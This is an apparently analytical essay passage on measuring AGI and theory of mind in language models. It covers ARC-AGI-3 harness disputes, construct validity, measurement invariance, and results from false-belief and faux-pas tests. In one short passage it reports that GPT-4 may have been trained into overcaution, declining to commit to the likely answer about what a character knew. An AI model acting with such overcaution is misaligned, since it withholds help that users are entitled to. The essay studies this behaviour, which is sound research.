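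Chollet designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, to fit this definition. In the original version, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks avoid language, pictures of real objects and common sense, because people and machines acquire these in very different amounts. A question about a social norm would be unfair because a language model may have read thousands of discussions of the norm, while a person from another culture may never have come across it.

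The tasks assume only "core knowledge", which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARC Prize 2025* as concepts that all people share and that children typically acquire before the age of four. Chollet's list covers objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Core knowledge about agents is the expectation that some objects have goals and pursue them efficiently. For example, someone who sees one shape following another may infer that the first is chasing and the second is fleeing.

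This is much less than full theory of mind, since an observer can recognise a chase without considering what either shape believes. Chollet thinks other primates share most of this core knowledge. He also thought the expectation about goals would be useful in the original ARC tasks, but perhaps not strictly necessary.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the newest version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A system plays unfamiliar games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. It gets no instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The games may include objects that act with intent, but they contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go".

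The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People learn to calm an angry customer or chair a difficult meeting, so the definition includes social skills, which the test leaves out. An ARC-AGI-3 score is evidence about those skills only if efficient learning in grid games predicts efficient learning among people. Chollet wrote that a good benchmark should establish how success on it relates to success on real-world tasks, and he called his claims about the wider importance of ARC highly speculative.

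His definition allows a social test. Designers could place a system among simulated people with invented customs and count how many encounters it needs to learn those customs. Such a test could also include a teacher, which ARC-AGI-3 lacks. If Herrmann and colleagues are right that children learn much of what they know from other people, then much of humans' efficiency at learning comes from their skill at learning from others.

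### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Soon after OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, prominent people claimed that it was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition or a test.

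ARC-AGI-3 supplied some of the most striking evidence. In March, the best AI systems had scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". At the maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

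OpenAI announced the 99.9% figure and claimed that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. Many people compared this with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* still describes as an enormous jump from Sol's score.

OpenAI had argued for its own set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and condense long conversations, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI's argument has some merit, because the people who set the human baseline could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with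 the Standard harness, which is also the fairer way to compare models from different companies.

The Standard harness leaves the model to decide which notes it will need later, which is a form of metacognitive control. But the Provider Adapter also gives the model its earlier reasoning back, so the gap between Astra's scores with the two harnesses does not measure how well it chooses what to note.

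Neither score is much evidence of social cognition. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a separate set-up where Astra could write and run code, it wrote a program to model the patrols' movements. This is sensible in a game with deterministic rules, but a human guard might accept a bribe or change his route after seeing an intruder.

ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" and acknowledged that its own games do not represent the complexity of the real world. The AGI Society noted that Astra had not yet been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can converse like a person, the Society's comparison lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

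The evidence on whether Astra avoids false statements was hard to interpret. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch post gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found a rate of 51% on its knowledge benchmark, down from 92%. The two tests may use different questions and definitions of hallucination, so the figures do not necessarily conflict. But it is unclear from them whether Astra would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' threshold of 5% on SimpleQA.

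### Counting only results

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test that measures machines by the share of paid human jobs they can do. The AGI Society lists both this proposal and measures of how long a task a system can complete on its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

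Task length, though not a definition of AGI, treats social cognition and metacognition as the economic definitions do, and counts them only when a job requires them. A system that cannot negotiate will fail at a job that involves negotiating with suppliers, but it does not need to understand suppliers if the job is only to sort their invoices.

Measuring outcomes requires no theory of how minds work. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues start from human psychology, but a machine's abilities may divide up differently. Measuring outcomes also avoids having to choose a weight for each ability. Nothing in CHC theory shows that theory of mind deserves 2% of a total score rather than 10%, but in a representative sample of work, its weight depends on how many tasks require it. If a fifth of the tasks depend on understanding other people, a system that cannot do so can lose up to a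 fifth of its score.

Burnell and colleagues' argument also depends on outcomes, since it rests on a prediction about failures at real tasks. A supporter of outcome definitions can reasonably ask why researchers should not just test those tasks.

Chollet accepts part of this. He thinks task performance is the right measure when people only want a system to do a specified task, but not when the system must handle situations its developers did not plan for. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. They therefore reject profit as a measure, including the $100 billion threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered. This is a good objection to counting revenue but a weaker one to the charter's definition, because an iPhone cannot do most people's jobs.

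More practically, a task score does not show why a system failed. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but that figure alone does not show what went wrong in the rest. Artificial Analysis's results, which TNW summarises, raise the same question. Astra gained on long knowledge-work tasks but lost about as much on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic importance, and also got worse at banking support.

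A support agent can fail because it misunderstands the customer, forgets a rule, uses the wrong tool or does not notice its own mistake. A developer has to know which of these happened in order to fix it. A bank considering the same agent for mortgage advice also needs to know, because an agent that misunderstands customers will probably give bad mortgage advice too, while one that uses the wrong tool may not.

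Supporters can answer that a definition does not have to diagnose failures, because testers can look for causes in the records of failed tasks without first deciding which abilities exist. This is a fair answer, but testers will still have to sort the failures into kinds. If an agent often misjudges what customers know, or is sure of wrong answers, it has social and metacognitive weaknesses, even if testers use other names for them.

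Testers can easily check whether a program runs, but not whether a bereaved customer felt understood. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate work in fields where they have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. If testers favour such tasks because they are easy to grade, social ability will count for less in the test than it does in the economy.

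### What each design would miss

Imagine a system that answers complaints for an electricity company. It reasons very well but is poor at judging what other people know or want and at noticing its own mistakes. A widow writes that her bill has gone up since her husband died. The system correctly works out that the household has lost a discount that was in his name, and explains the tariff in detail. It does not realise that she is afraid of being cut off, and it wrongly tells her, with complete certainty, that she has missed the deadline for a hardship grant.

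Hendrycks and colleagues would score this system between 88% and 94% if it failed the items described earlier. It could score even higher, because strong reasoning could be enough to answer written theory-of-mind questions, on which GPT-5 already got full marks, and wide knowledge could keep its hallucination rate low. The system would then look like a nearly complete AGI, because none of the items tests whether it can respond to a worry that someone has not put into words or express the right amount of doubt.

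The system could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and might learn the company's new billing software faster than any employee. Its social weakness would not affect the score. Poor self-monitoring might slow it down in some games, but testers would see only that it had used too many actions.

An outcome test would catch the problem if it included complaints like the widow's and graded the replies on whether they helped. But if nine in ten complaints are simple billing errors, the system might resolve 90% of all cases. The company could not tell from that figure that the unresolved 10% came from customers in distress, or that the system had been as confident in its answers to them as in the rest.

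## The case that tests made for people do not carry over to machines

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for theory of mind because it matched human accuracy on two sets of questions. Such a score would be reasonable evidence of theory of mind in a person, but critics think it is much weaker evidence in a machine. Some want researchers to stop giving machines tests made for people.

### Why a score means something in people

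Psychologists who design a test start with a theory of an ability. They write questions whose answers should depend on that ability, give them to a sample from a defined population, and keep the questions whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. They then check whether the scores correlate with other signs of the ability.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities. For example, people's scores on a new theory-of-mind test should agree more with their scores on older theory-of-mind tests than with their scores on a vocabulary test.

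These checks justify inferring ability from a score only for the population that the psychologists tested. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers must justify this inference again for language models. They compare the usual practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

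One reason to doubt that these tests carry over is that a machine can reach a human score in a different way than a person does. Chollet describes how developers can give a system skill by building in their own knowledge or by training it on large amounts of data. He mentions ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s. Its developer, Evans, worked out how to solve one kind of intelligence-test problem and wrote the solution into the program.

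A program can sometimes get a humanlike score in a trivial way. On one personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, people's average scores on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66. Agreeing with some of the statements lowers the score, so a program that agrees with everything can end up near the middle of the scale and look like an average person. Sühr and colleagues report that some language models answer in much this way. High scores on a difficult test of ability are harder to get by accident, so this example counts more against personality tests than against tests of theory of mind.

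The usual checks are also harder to interpret in machines, because larger models with more training data tend to do better on most benchmarks. If models that do well on one theory-of-mind test also do well on another, Sühr and colleagues' argument implies that the tests may only be measuring model size.

### When the same score means different things

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if the same score means the same level of ability in both. Suppose a school sets a maths test with long written questions. A pupil who is still learning the language may be as good at maths as a classmate but score lower because she misreads the questions. The test is not invariant, and the school would underestimate her maths ability if it compared their scores.

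Sühr and colleagues use a formal definition that Meredith published in 1993. Let X be the answers, ξ (the Greek letter xi) the true level of the ability or trait, and g the group:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of answers, and the equation means that this distribution does not depend on group for test-takers at the same level y. The percentiles that Burnell and colleagues propose rely on a similar condition. A machine at the 80th percentile for social cognition has as much social cognition as a person at that percentile only if the tests work the same way for both.

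To check for invariance, researchers often model each answer as

X = α + λξ + ε

where α is a baseline, ε is noise, and λ, called the loading, measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. They estimate these values separately for each group. If the loadings differ, the same answer carries different information about the trait in the two groups.

Sühr and colleagues tried this with a personality statement, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the statement's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers (the square of the loading). When the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times, the loading fell to 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. GPT-4's answers depended almost as much on neuroticism, with a loading of 0.24. Invariance therefore failed, and the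 researchers concluded that they could not use the statement to measure GPT-4's personality.

This is a clear illustration of the method but weak evidence about models in general. The human figures describe differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures describe random variation in one model's answers, so it would be surprising if the two had the same structure. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that invariance also failed when they created variation in other ways, such as assigning the model different personas.

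A better comparison might treat many models as individuals, but it is unclear which models would make a representative sample. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from the same few originals.

Evidence about behaviour shows more directly whether a test is useful. The 2026 version of the paper cites Jung and colleagues, who compared models' rankings on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their rankings on related tasks. They concluded that the tests do not transfer to language models. Researchers could check theory-of-mind tests in the same way, by seeing whether the models with the best scores also deal best with what users know and want.

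### How often benchmark designers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how designers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

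Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, 32.4% compared it with human performance, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some invented ones. The review's example of an invented task is FANToM, one of the two theory-of-mind sets that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

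These counts show that designers often leave out the argument for validity, but a good test can be poorly justified, so the counts do not measure how many of the benchmarks are invalid. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and the experts' judgements were only moderately consistent. When two of them coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

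Bean and colleagues accept testing models but want better benchmarks. They judge GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, to be generally valid for school maths, but think the claim that it measures "logical reasoning" needs a clearer argument. Similarly, a set of questions about who knows what in a written conversation could be a good test of answering such questions without being a good test of understanding people.

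### Models as players of roles

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) raises a different doubt about whether a model's words express anything of its own. A language model produces likely continuations of a text. A chatbot's text begins with a hidden passage that introduces a helpful assistant, so the model continues as such an assistant would. On this account, the model is playing a character. The character may have beliefs and intentions, but it makes little sense to attribute them literally to the model.

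The game of twenty questions illustrates why a test made for people may not carry over to machines. A person who agrees to think of an object chooses one and sticks to it. A chatbot may choose nothing and only give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well, so its statement about what it had in mind does not report an earlier choice.

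The objection is strong against self-reports like this one, and it matters for metacognition because a model playing a modest expert might express doubt as modest experts do, even when its answers are reliable. But the result of the game depends on the set-up. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could write the object down in a hidden monologue, and reasoning models have a place to write it.

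The role-play objection is much weaker when a model answers new problems correctly. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, because the role does not require a real operation. But a model playing a perceptive person still has to work out where the woman in an unfamiliar story will look for her keys. If it repeatedly answers such questions correctly, calling its behavior role-play does not explain how it does so.

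Shanahan and colleagues think a model's behaviour can still be understood, and can still do harm, when the model is role-playing. They suggest generating an answer several times to tell whether a false statement is made up or based on outdated information. A model that is making something up will tend to give different answers, while one that learned outdated information will keep giving the same one. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final might consistently name France as champions. They note that a chatbot that can send email or spend money can do real harm while playing a part.

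Their account mainly concerns base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into commercial assistants. They said it was unclear how well it applies after that training. Shanahan's page *Large Language Models* adds that the limitation is not inherent and that changes to these systems could gradually make it legitimate to attribute beliefs to them more literally.

### The reply from what a system does

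Burnell and colleagues define their ten faculties by what a system can accomplish rather than how it does so, a distinction for which they cite the vision scientist David Marr. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both be used to add, although they work very differently. By this definition, a machine that reliably responds appropriately in social situations has that part of social cognition, whatever happens inside it.

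Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and they list construct validity among the sources of uncertainty in their scores. They also avoid scoring short-term and long-term memory separately, because machines may not share these mechanisms of the human brain. But they are not entirely consistent, because they also say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which is a condition on how a system reaches its answers.

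Their reply deals with the complaint that machines work differently from people, but testers still need to know something about how machines work, because a test covers only a small sample of situations. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, contrast a system that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. Both could get full marks on sums from the table, but only the general method would work on new numbers. Testers can look for this difference without requiring the machine to use a human method, for instance by altering familiar false-belief stories.

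### What research on animals suggests

Psychologists already study abilities in creatures whose brains differ greatly from ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of the kea, a New Zealand parrot that solves problems by statistical inference. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* that researchers should apply this field's methods to language models.

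The precedent shows that an ability can be studied outside the population in which psychologists first described it. It gives less support to trusting a single score, because researchers usually need a series of experiments to rule out simpler explanations, as the chimpanzee studies showed. Language models also present a problem that parrots do not, since their training data may include descriptions of the experiment.

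Animal researchers also worry about tests that an animal can fail despite having the ability being tested. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may ignore a mark on its face because the mark doesn't bother it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the same concern to machines. Competence is an underlying capacity, while performance is what a system does on a particular occasion. A machine can perform well without the competence, or badly despite having it.

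Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where unequal conditions changed the result. One study found that people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no examples. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

The answer format can also hide an ability. Some models assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, but do worse when asked which sentence is better. Similarly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model that cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format may still show competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

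Supporters of a model could explain away every failure by blaming an extra demand of the task. Millière and Rathkopf accept this explanation only if the demand actually lowers performance and is separate from the ability under test. The second condition can be hard to apply to social cognition. Trouble with a multiple-choice format is clearly separate from theory of mind, but losing track of who heard which remark may be part of what a theory-of-mind test should detect. In any case, a customer will get little benefit from a social ability that appears only in a model's probabilities.

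### Which questions experiments can answer

Much of the dispute is empirical. Researchers can test whether a model's score holds up on new questions and in other formats, and whether it predicts how the model treats people in conversation. They can also run checks that would be impossible with people, such as controlling what a model learned or changing its internal workings to see whether the score changes. If a test passes these checks in machines, Sühr and colleagues' main objection to using it becomes much weaker.

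The remaining disagreement is about what "theory of mind" means. If it means reliably predicting what people will think and do, a machine could have it without having beliefs of its own. If it also requires literal beliefs, or the process that people use, predicting well would not be enough. Millière and Rathkopf warn that including the biology of the brain in the definition rules out machines by logic, whatever experiments show.

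Someone buying a customer-service system can leave this question open and look at how the system treats customers. But anyone who claims that a machine has matched human intelligence has to choose a definition of intelligence first, because two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about the claim.

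## What theory-of-mind tests show about language models

Most research on theory of mind in language models uses false-belief tasks, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers. In these tasks, a tester can reverse the right answer by changing one detail of the story, which helps show where a model's answers come from.

### One story and its controls

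In a typical task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. The tester asks what is in the bag (popcorn) and what Sam believes is in it (chocolate). Three-year-olds often answer "popcorn" to both questions because they do not separate what Sam knows from what they know themselves.

A model that gets both answers right may have worked out what Sam believes. It may also be relying on a similar story from its training data, or following a crude rule, such as always answering that the character is wrong. Testers check for such rules with control stories that keep most of the wording but change the facts that determine Sam's belief.

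| Version of the story | What Sam believes | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag of popcorn, labelled "chocolate" | Chocolate | "Popcorn": the model confuses Sam's knowledge with its own |
| Sam looks inside before reading the label | Popcorn | "Chocolate": the model repeats the label or assumes that characters are always wrong |
| A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and she believes him | Popcorn | "Chocolate": the model ignores what Sam has heard |
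| The label correctly reads "popcorn" | Popcorn | "Chocolate": the model expects a mistake where there is no reason for one |
| Bag of chocolate, labelled "popcorn" | Popcorn | "Chocolate": the model favours one word, or confuses Sam's knowledge with its own |
| Transparent bag of popcorn, labelled "chocolate" | Popcorn | "Chocolate": the model misses that Sam can see the popcorn, or that this matters more than the label |

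In the transparent version, the bag is clear plastic, and nobody opens it or tells Sam anything. The model has to infer that she can see the popcorn and will believe what she sees rather than the "chocolate" label. A model that answers "chocolate" may be unable to track Sam's belief, or it may only have missed that she can see through the plastic. A tester can help separate these explanations by also asking whether Sam can see the popcorn.

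### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's reply

The popcorn story comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023) by Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford. He released the first version in February 2023, reporting that a GPT-3.5 model had solved 90% of his false-belief tasks. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged by itself in models trained to predict text. People in stories often believe different things, so a model that tracked their beliefs would predict the next word better.

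The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), which kept Kosinski's set-up but altered the stories. GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam believed was in the bag. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% with the original bag and 95% with a transparent bag, where the right answer is popcorn. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

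Ullman also altered the other common kind of false-belief task, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket. But when Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, even though Mark had moved the cat himself. This failure is more damaging than the one with the transparent bag, because the correct answer doesn't depend on knowing what people can see through plastic.

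An accidental double space in the prompt, which has no bearing on Sam's mind, changed one of the results. In the transparent version, GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loved eating. Popcorn was the likelier answer (58%) until the extra space made chocolate likelier.

Ullman thought such failures should outweigh a high average, just as failing completely at 213 × 261 would show that a machine had not learned to multiply, even if it got many small products right. Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of his 40 tasks, and that a few selected failures do not show how often a model fails. That is true, but a few clear failures can still count against the claim that a model has a general method for tracking beliefs.

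Kosinski revised his tests during 2023. In the final version, each of the 40 tasks consists of a false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model answers two questions about each of the eight stories and gets credit for the task only if all 16 answers are right. Someone guessing between two words would pass a task about once in 65,000 attempts. A model that got 98% of individual answers right would solve only about 72% of the tasks if its mistakes were random.

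GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and then to 20% when he added the controls. It therefore failed at least one control in two thirds of the tasks it had seemed to solve. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. GPT-4 did better on mislabelled containers (90%) than on moved objects (60%).

Kosinski compared GPT-4's 75% with the average for six-year-olds in 178 earlier studies. The comparison is rough because most studies of children use more lenient scoring. It also covers only one kind of task, so it does not mean that GPT-4 understood people as well as a six-year-old does. Across the 11 models Kosinski tested, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98, which he took as a sign that a single ability was behind both. But if Sühr and colleagues are right, the correlation may reflect little more than model size.

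A more telling result came when Kosinski gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which mentions only a bag of popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would believe it held popcorn. The misleading label made chocolate a more likely answer, and once it was clear that Sam had not looked inside, GPT-4 predicted chocolate with certainty. Throughout, it correctly predicted that the bag contained popcorn. A model that simply repeated the most recently mentioned snack would not have distinguished Sam's belief from the bag's contents.

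Kosinski thought that failures with transparent containers might show a poor grasp of transparency rather than a lack of theory of mind. He compared them to an intelligence-test question that children from poor families got wrong because they did not know the word "regatta". In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested such explanations by altering the transparent-container story in small steps. Their results suggest that models often fail because they do not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This mistake is more about what people see than about what they believe, but it still matters to anyone who relies on the model's predictions.

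### How the models compared with people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested both models and people, whereas neither Kosinski nor Ullman gave their stories to a new group of people. The five kinds of test covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories" about things such as lies and misunderstandings. The researchers gave each test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B in 15 separate chats, and compared the results with those of 250 people. They also wrote new items for every test that was already public.

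People and all three models scored close to 100% on the false-belief stories, including the new ones. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but clearly worse on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, did better than people on faux pas and worse on irony, hints and strange stories.

Strachan and colleagues also gave alterations like Ullman's to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but the people failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would have no trouble with such changes. If people also fail on an alteration, a machine's failure on it is weak evidence that the machine lacks something people have.

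The researchers reinterpreted the faux pas results after investigating further. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the only answer scored as correct is "no." GPT-4 identified that Jill would be hurt, but it usually answered that the story did not give enough information about what Lisa knew.

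Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for this. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might generate several explanations but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely one but not commit to it. They then asked GPT-4 whether characters like Lisa more likely knew or did not know, and it answered correctly for every story, which supports the third reason. They suspect that training to prevent false statements had made the model too cautious.

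However, "she didn't know" was the right answer to every one of these stories, so a model that always gave that answer would also have scored 100%. To rule this out, the researchers wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker did not know, in another it suggested that the speaker did, and in the third it was neutral. GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence, as did those of the 900 people who took this test. In the neutral version, 42 of GPT-4's 90 answers expressed uncertainty, compared with 28 of 303 answers from people.

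LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral version from the version in which the speaker knew, and it always reported that somebody had said something they should not have. Its better-than-human score on the original faux pas test probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker did not know. The original test therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order.

"There is not enough information" is arguably a mistake even though nothing in the story establishes whether Lisa knew, because people in conversation usually have to act on the most likely explanation. If Jill asked an assistant whether Lisa had meant to be rude, refusing to guess would be little help.

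Strachan and colleagues add that false-belief stories are hard for people partly because they have to set aside their own view of the world. A machine without such a view may not face this difficulty, so a person and a machine with equal scores do not necessarily have equal ability, which is a problem of measurement invariance.

### Stating a belief and using it

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) replaced short stories with conversations in which people come and go. Suppose three friends are discussing a holiday, one leaves to take a call, and the others change the destination before she returns. A tester can ask where she thinks they are going, who knows about the change, and who could answer a question about the new destination. All three answers depend on what she missed. If a model gets one right and another wrong, it is probably not keeping a consistent record of what each person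 knows.

The models of 2023 did significantly worse than people on FANToM, even when asked to reason step by step. Later models improved, but their scores remained low under strict marking, which requires a model to answer a whole set of questions correctly. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o did this only 11% of the time and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview 44% of the time. If Hendrycks and colleagues used the same marking when they credited GPT-5 with human-level accuracy on FANToM, models improved very quickly between o1-preview and GPT-5.

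Models can also correctly state what a person knows but fail to use it when predicting or judging her behaviour. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, a model may correctly answer that she does not know the milk is sour. It may then predict that she will complain to the shop instead of paying for the milk, or call her foolish for buying it. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests this with short everyday stories, asking what a person knows, what she will do, and whether her behaviour was reasonable. The leading models of 2024 did much better on the first question than on the other two, and their scores varied greatly with the type of situation.

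The gap matters because assistants rarely face a question as explicit as "does she know that the milk is sour?" *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* found a similar gap, in which models correctly stated what a character could know but then wrote dialogue that revealed more than that. A test of false beliefs alone would miss both failures.

In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone else will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. In a game of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always plays rock, a model has literal theory of mind, in this narrow sense, if it predicts rock, and functional theory of mind if it then plays paper.

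Riemer and colleagues tested models in matrix games, whose possible outcomes fit in a small table, against partners that followed very simple strategies. Models sometimes predicted their partners' moves well but played badly, and sometimes played well despite predicting badly. They conclude that tests should measure functional theory of mind directly, because that is what usually matters when a model deals with others. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the mismatch as a gap between knowing and doing.

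Poor play in such a game does not necessarily mean that a model understands other minds poorly. A player needs only a record of past moves to beat someone who always plays rock, and a model can correctly predict rock but still lose by playing scissors. Functional tests are therefore better at predicting how a model will perform with others than at showing why it fails. Researchers have begun to build more demanding tests for agents that act in an environment, such as *EnactToM* (2026). Social deduction games, in which players hide their roles, are more demanding still.

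### Reasoning models and the failures that remain

Two studies from early 2026 reach different conclusions about whether models that reason at length before answering do better at theory of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on three sets of questions. HiToM tests beliefs nested up to four deep, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev will look. ToMATO uses conversations between models that play characters. ToMBench covers emotions, desires and intentions as well as beliefs. The table gives most of this study's results as percentages of correct answers.

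| Models compared (non-reasoning / reasoning) | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |

Reasoning improved scores on ToMBench, where o3 came close to the 85.4% human accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues use. It slightly lowered scores on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. Gong and colleagues found that wrong answers on HiToM tended to be long, and that o3's score fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. They conclude that long reasoning can hurt performance on social tasks.

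A simpler explanation may be that some of DeepSeek-R1's answers on HiToM were wrong only because it ran out of space before finishing. Where they could, the researchers limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), very roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after at most 1,500 tokens and answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That fits their explanation, but the score would also be expected to rise if the model had been running out of space.

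They also found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B did markedly better on HiToM without a list of answer options. The models' written reasoning suggested they had been looking for the most plausible option instead of working out the answer from the story. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut, unless comparing the options also made the answers longer.

The second study is more favourable to reasoning. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new versions of Ullman's alterations and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. In one, a transparent shoebox labelled with a shoe brand contains toys. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but Claude with its reasoning switched off earned only half the marks. Reasoning models also did well when the character could not read, had heard the truth from a friend,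 or had written the misleading label himself.

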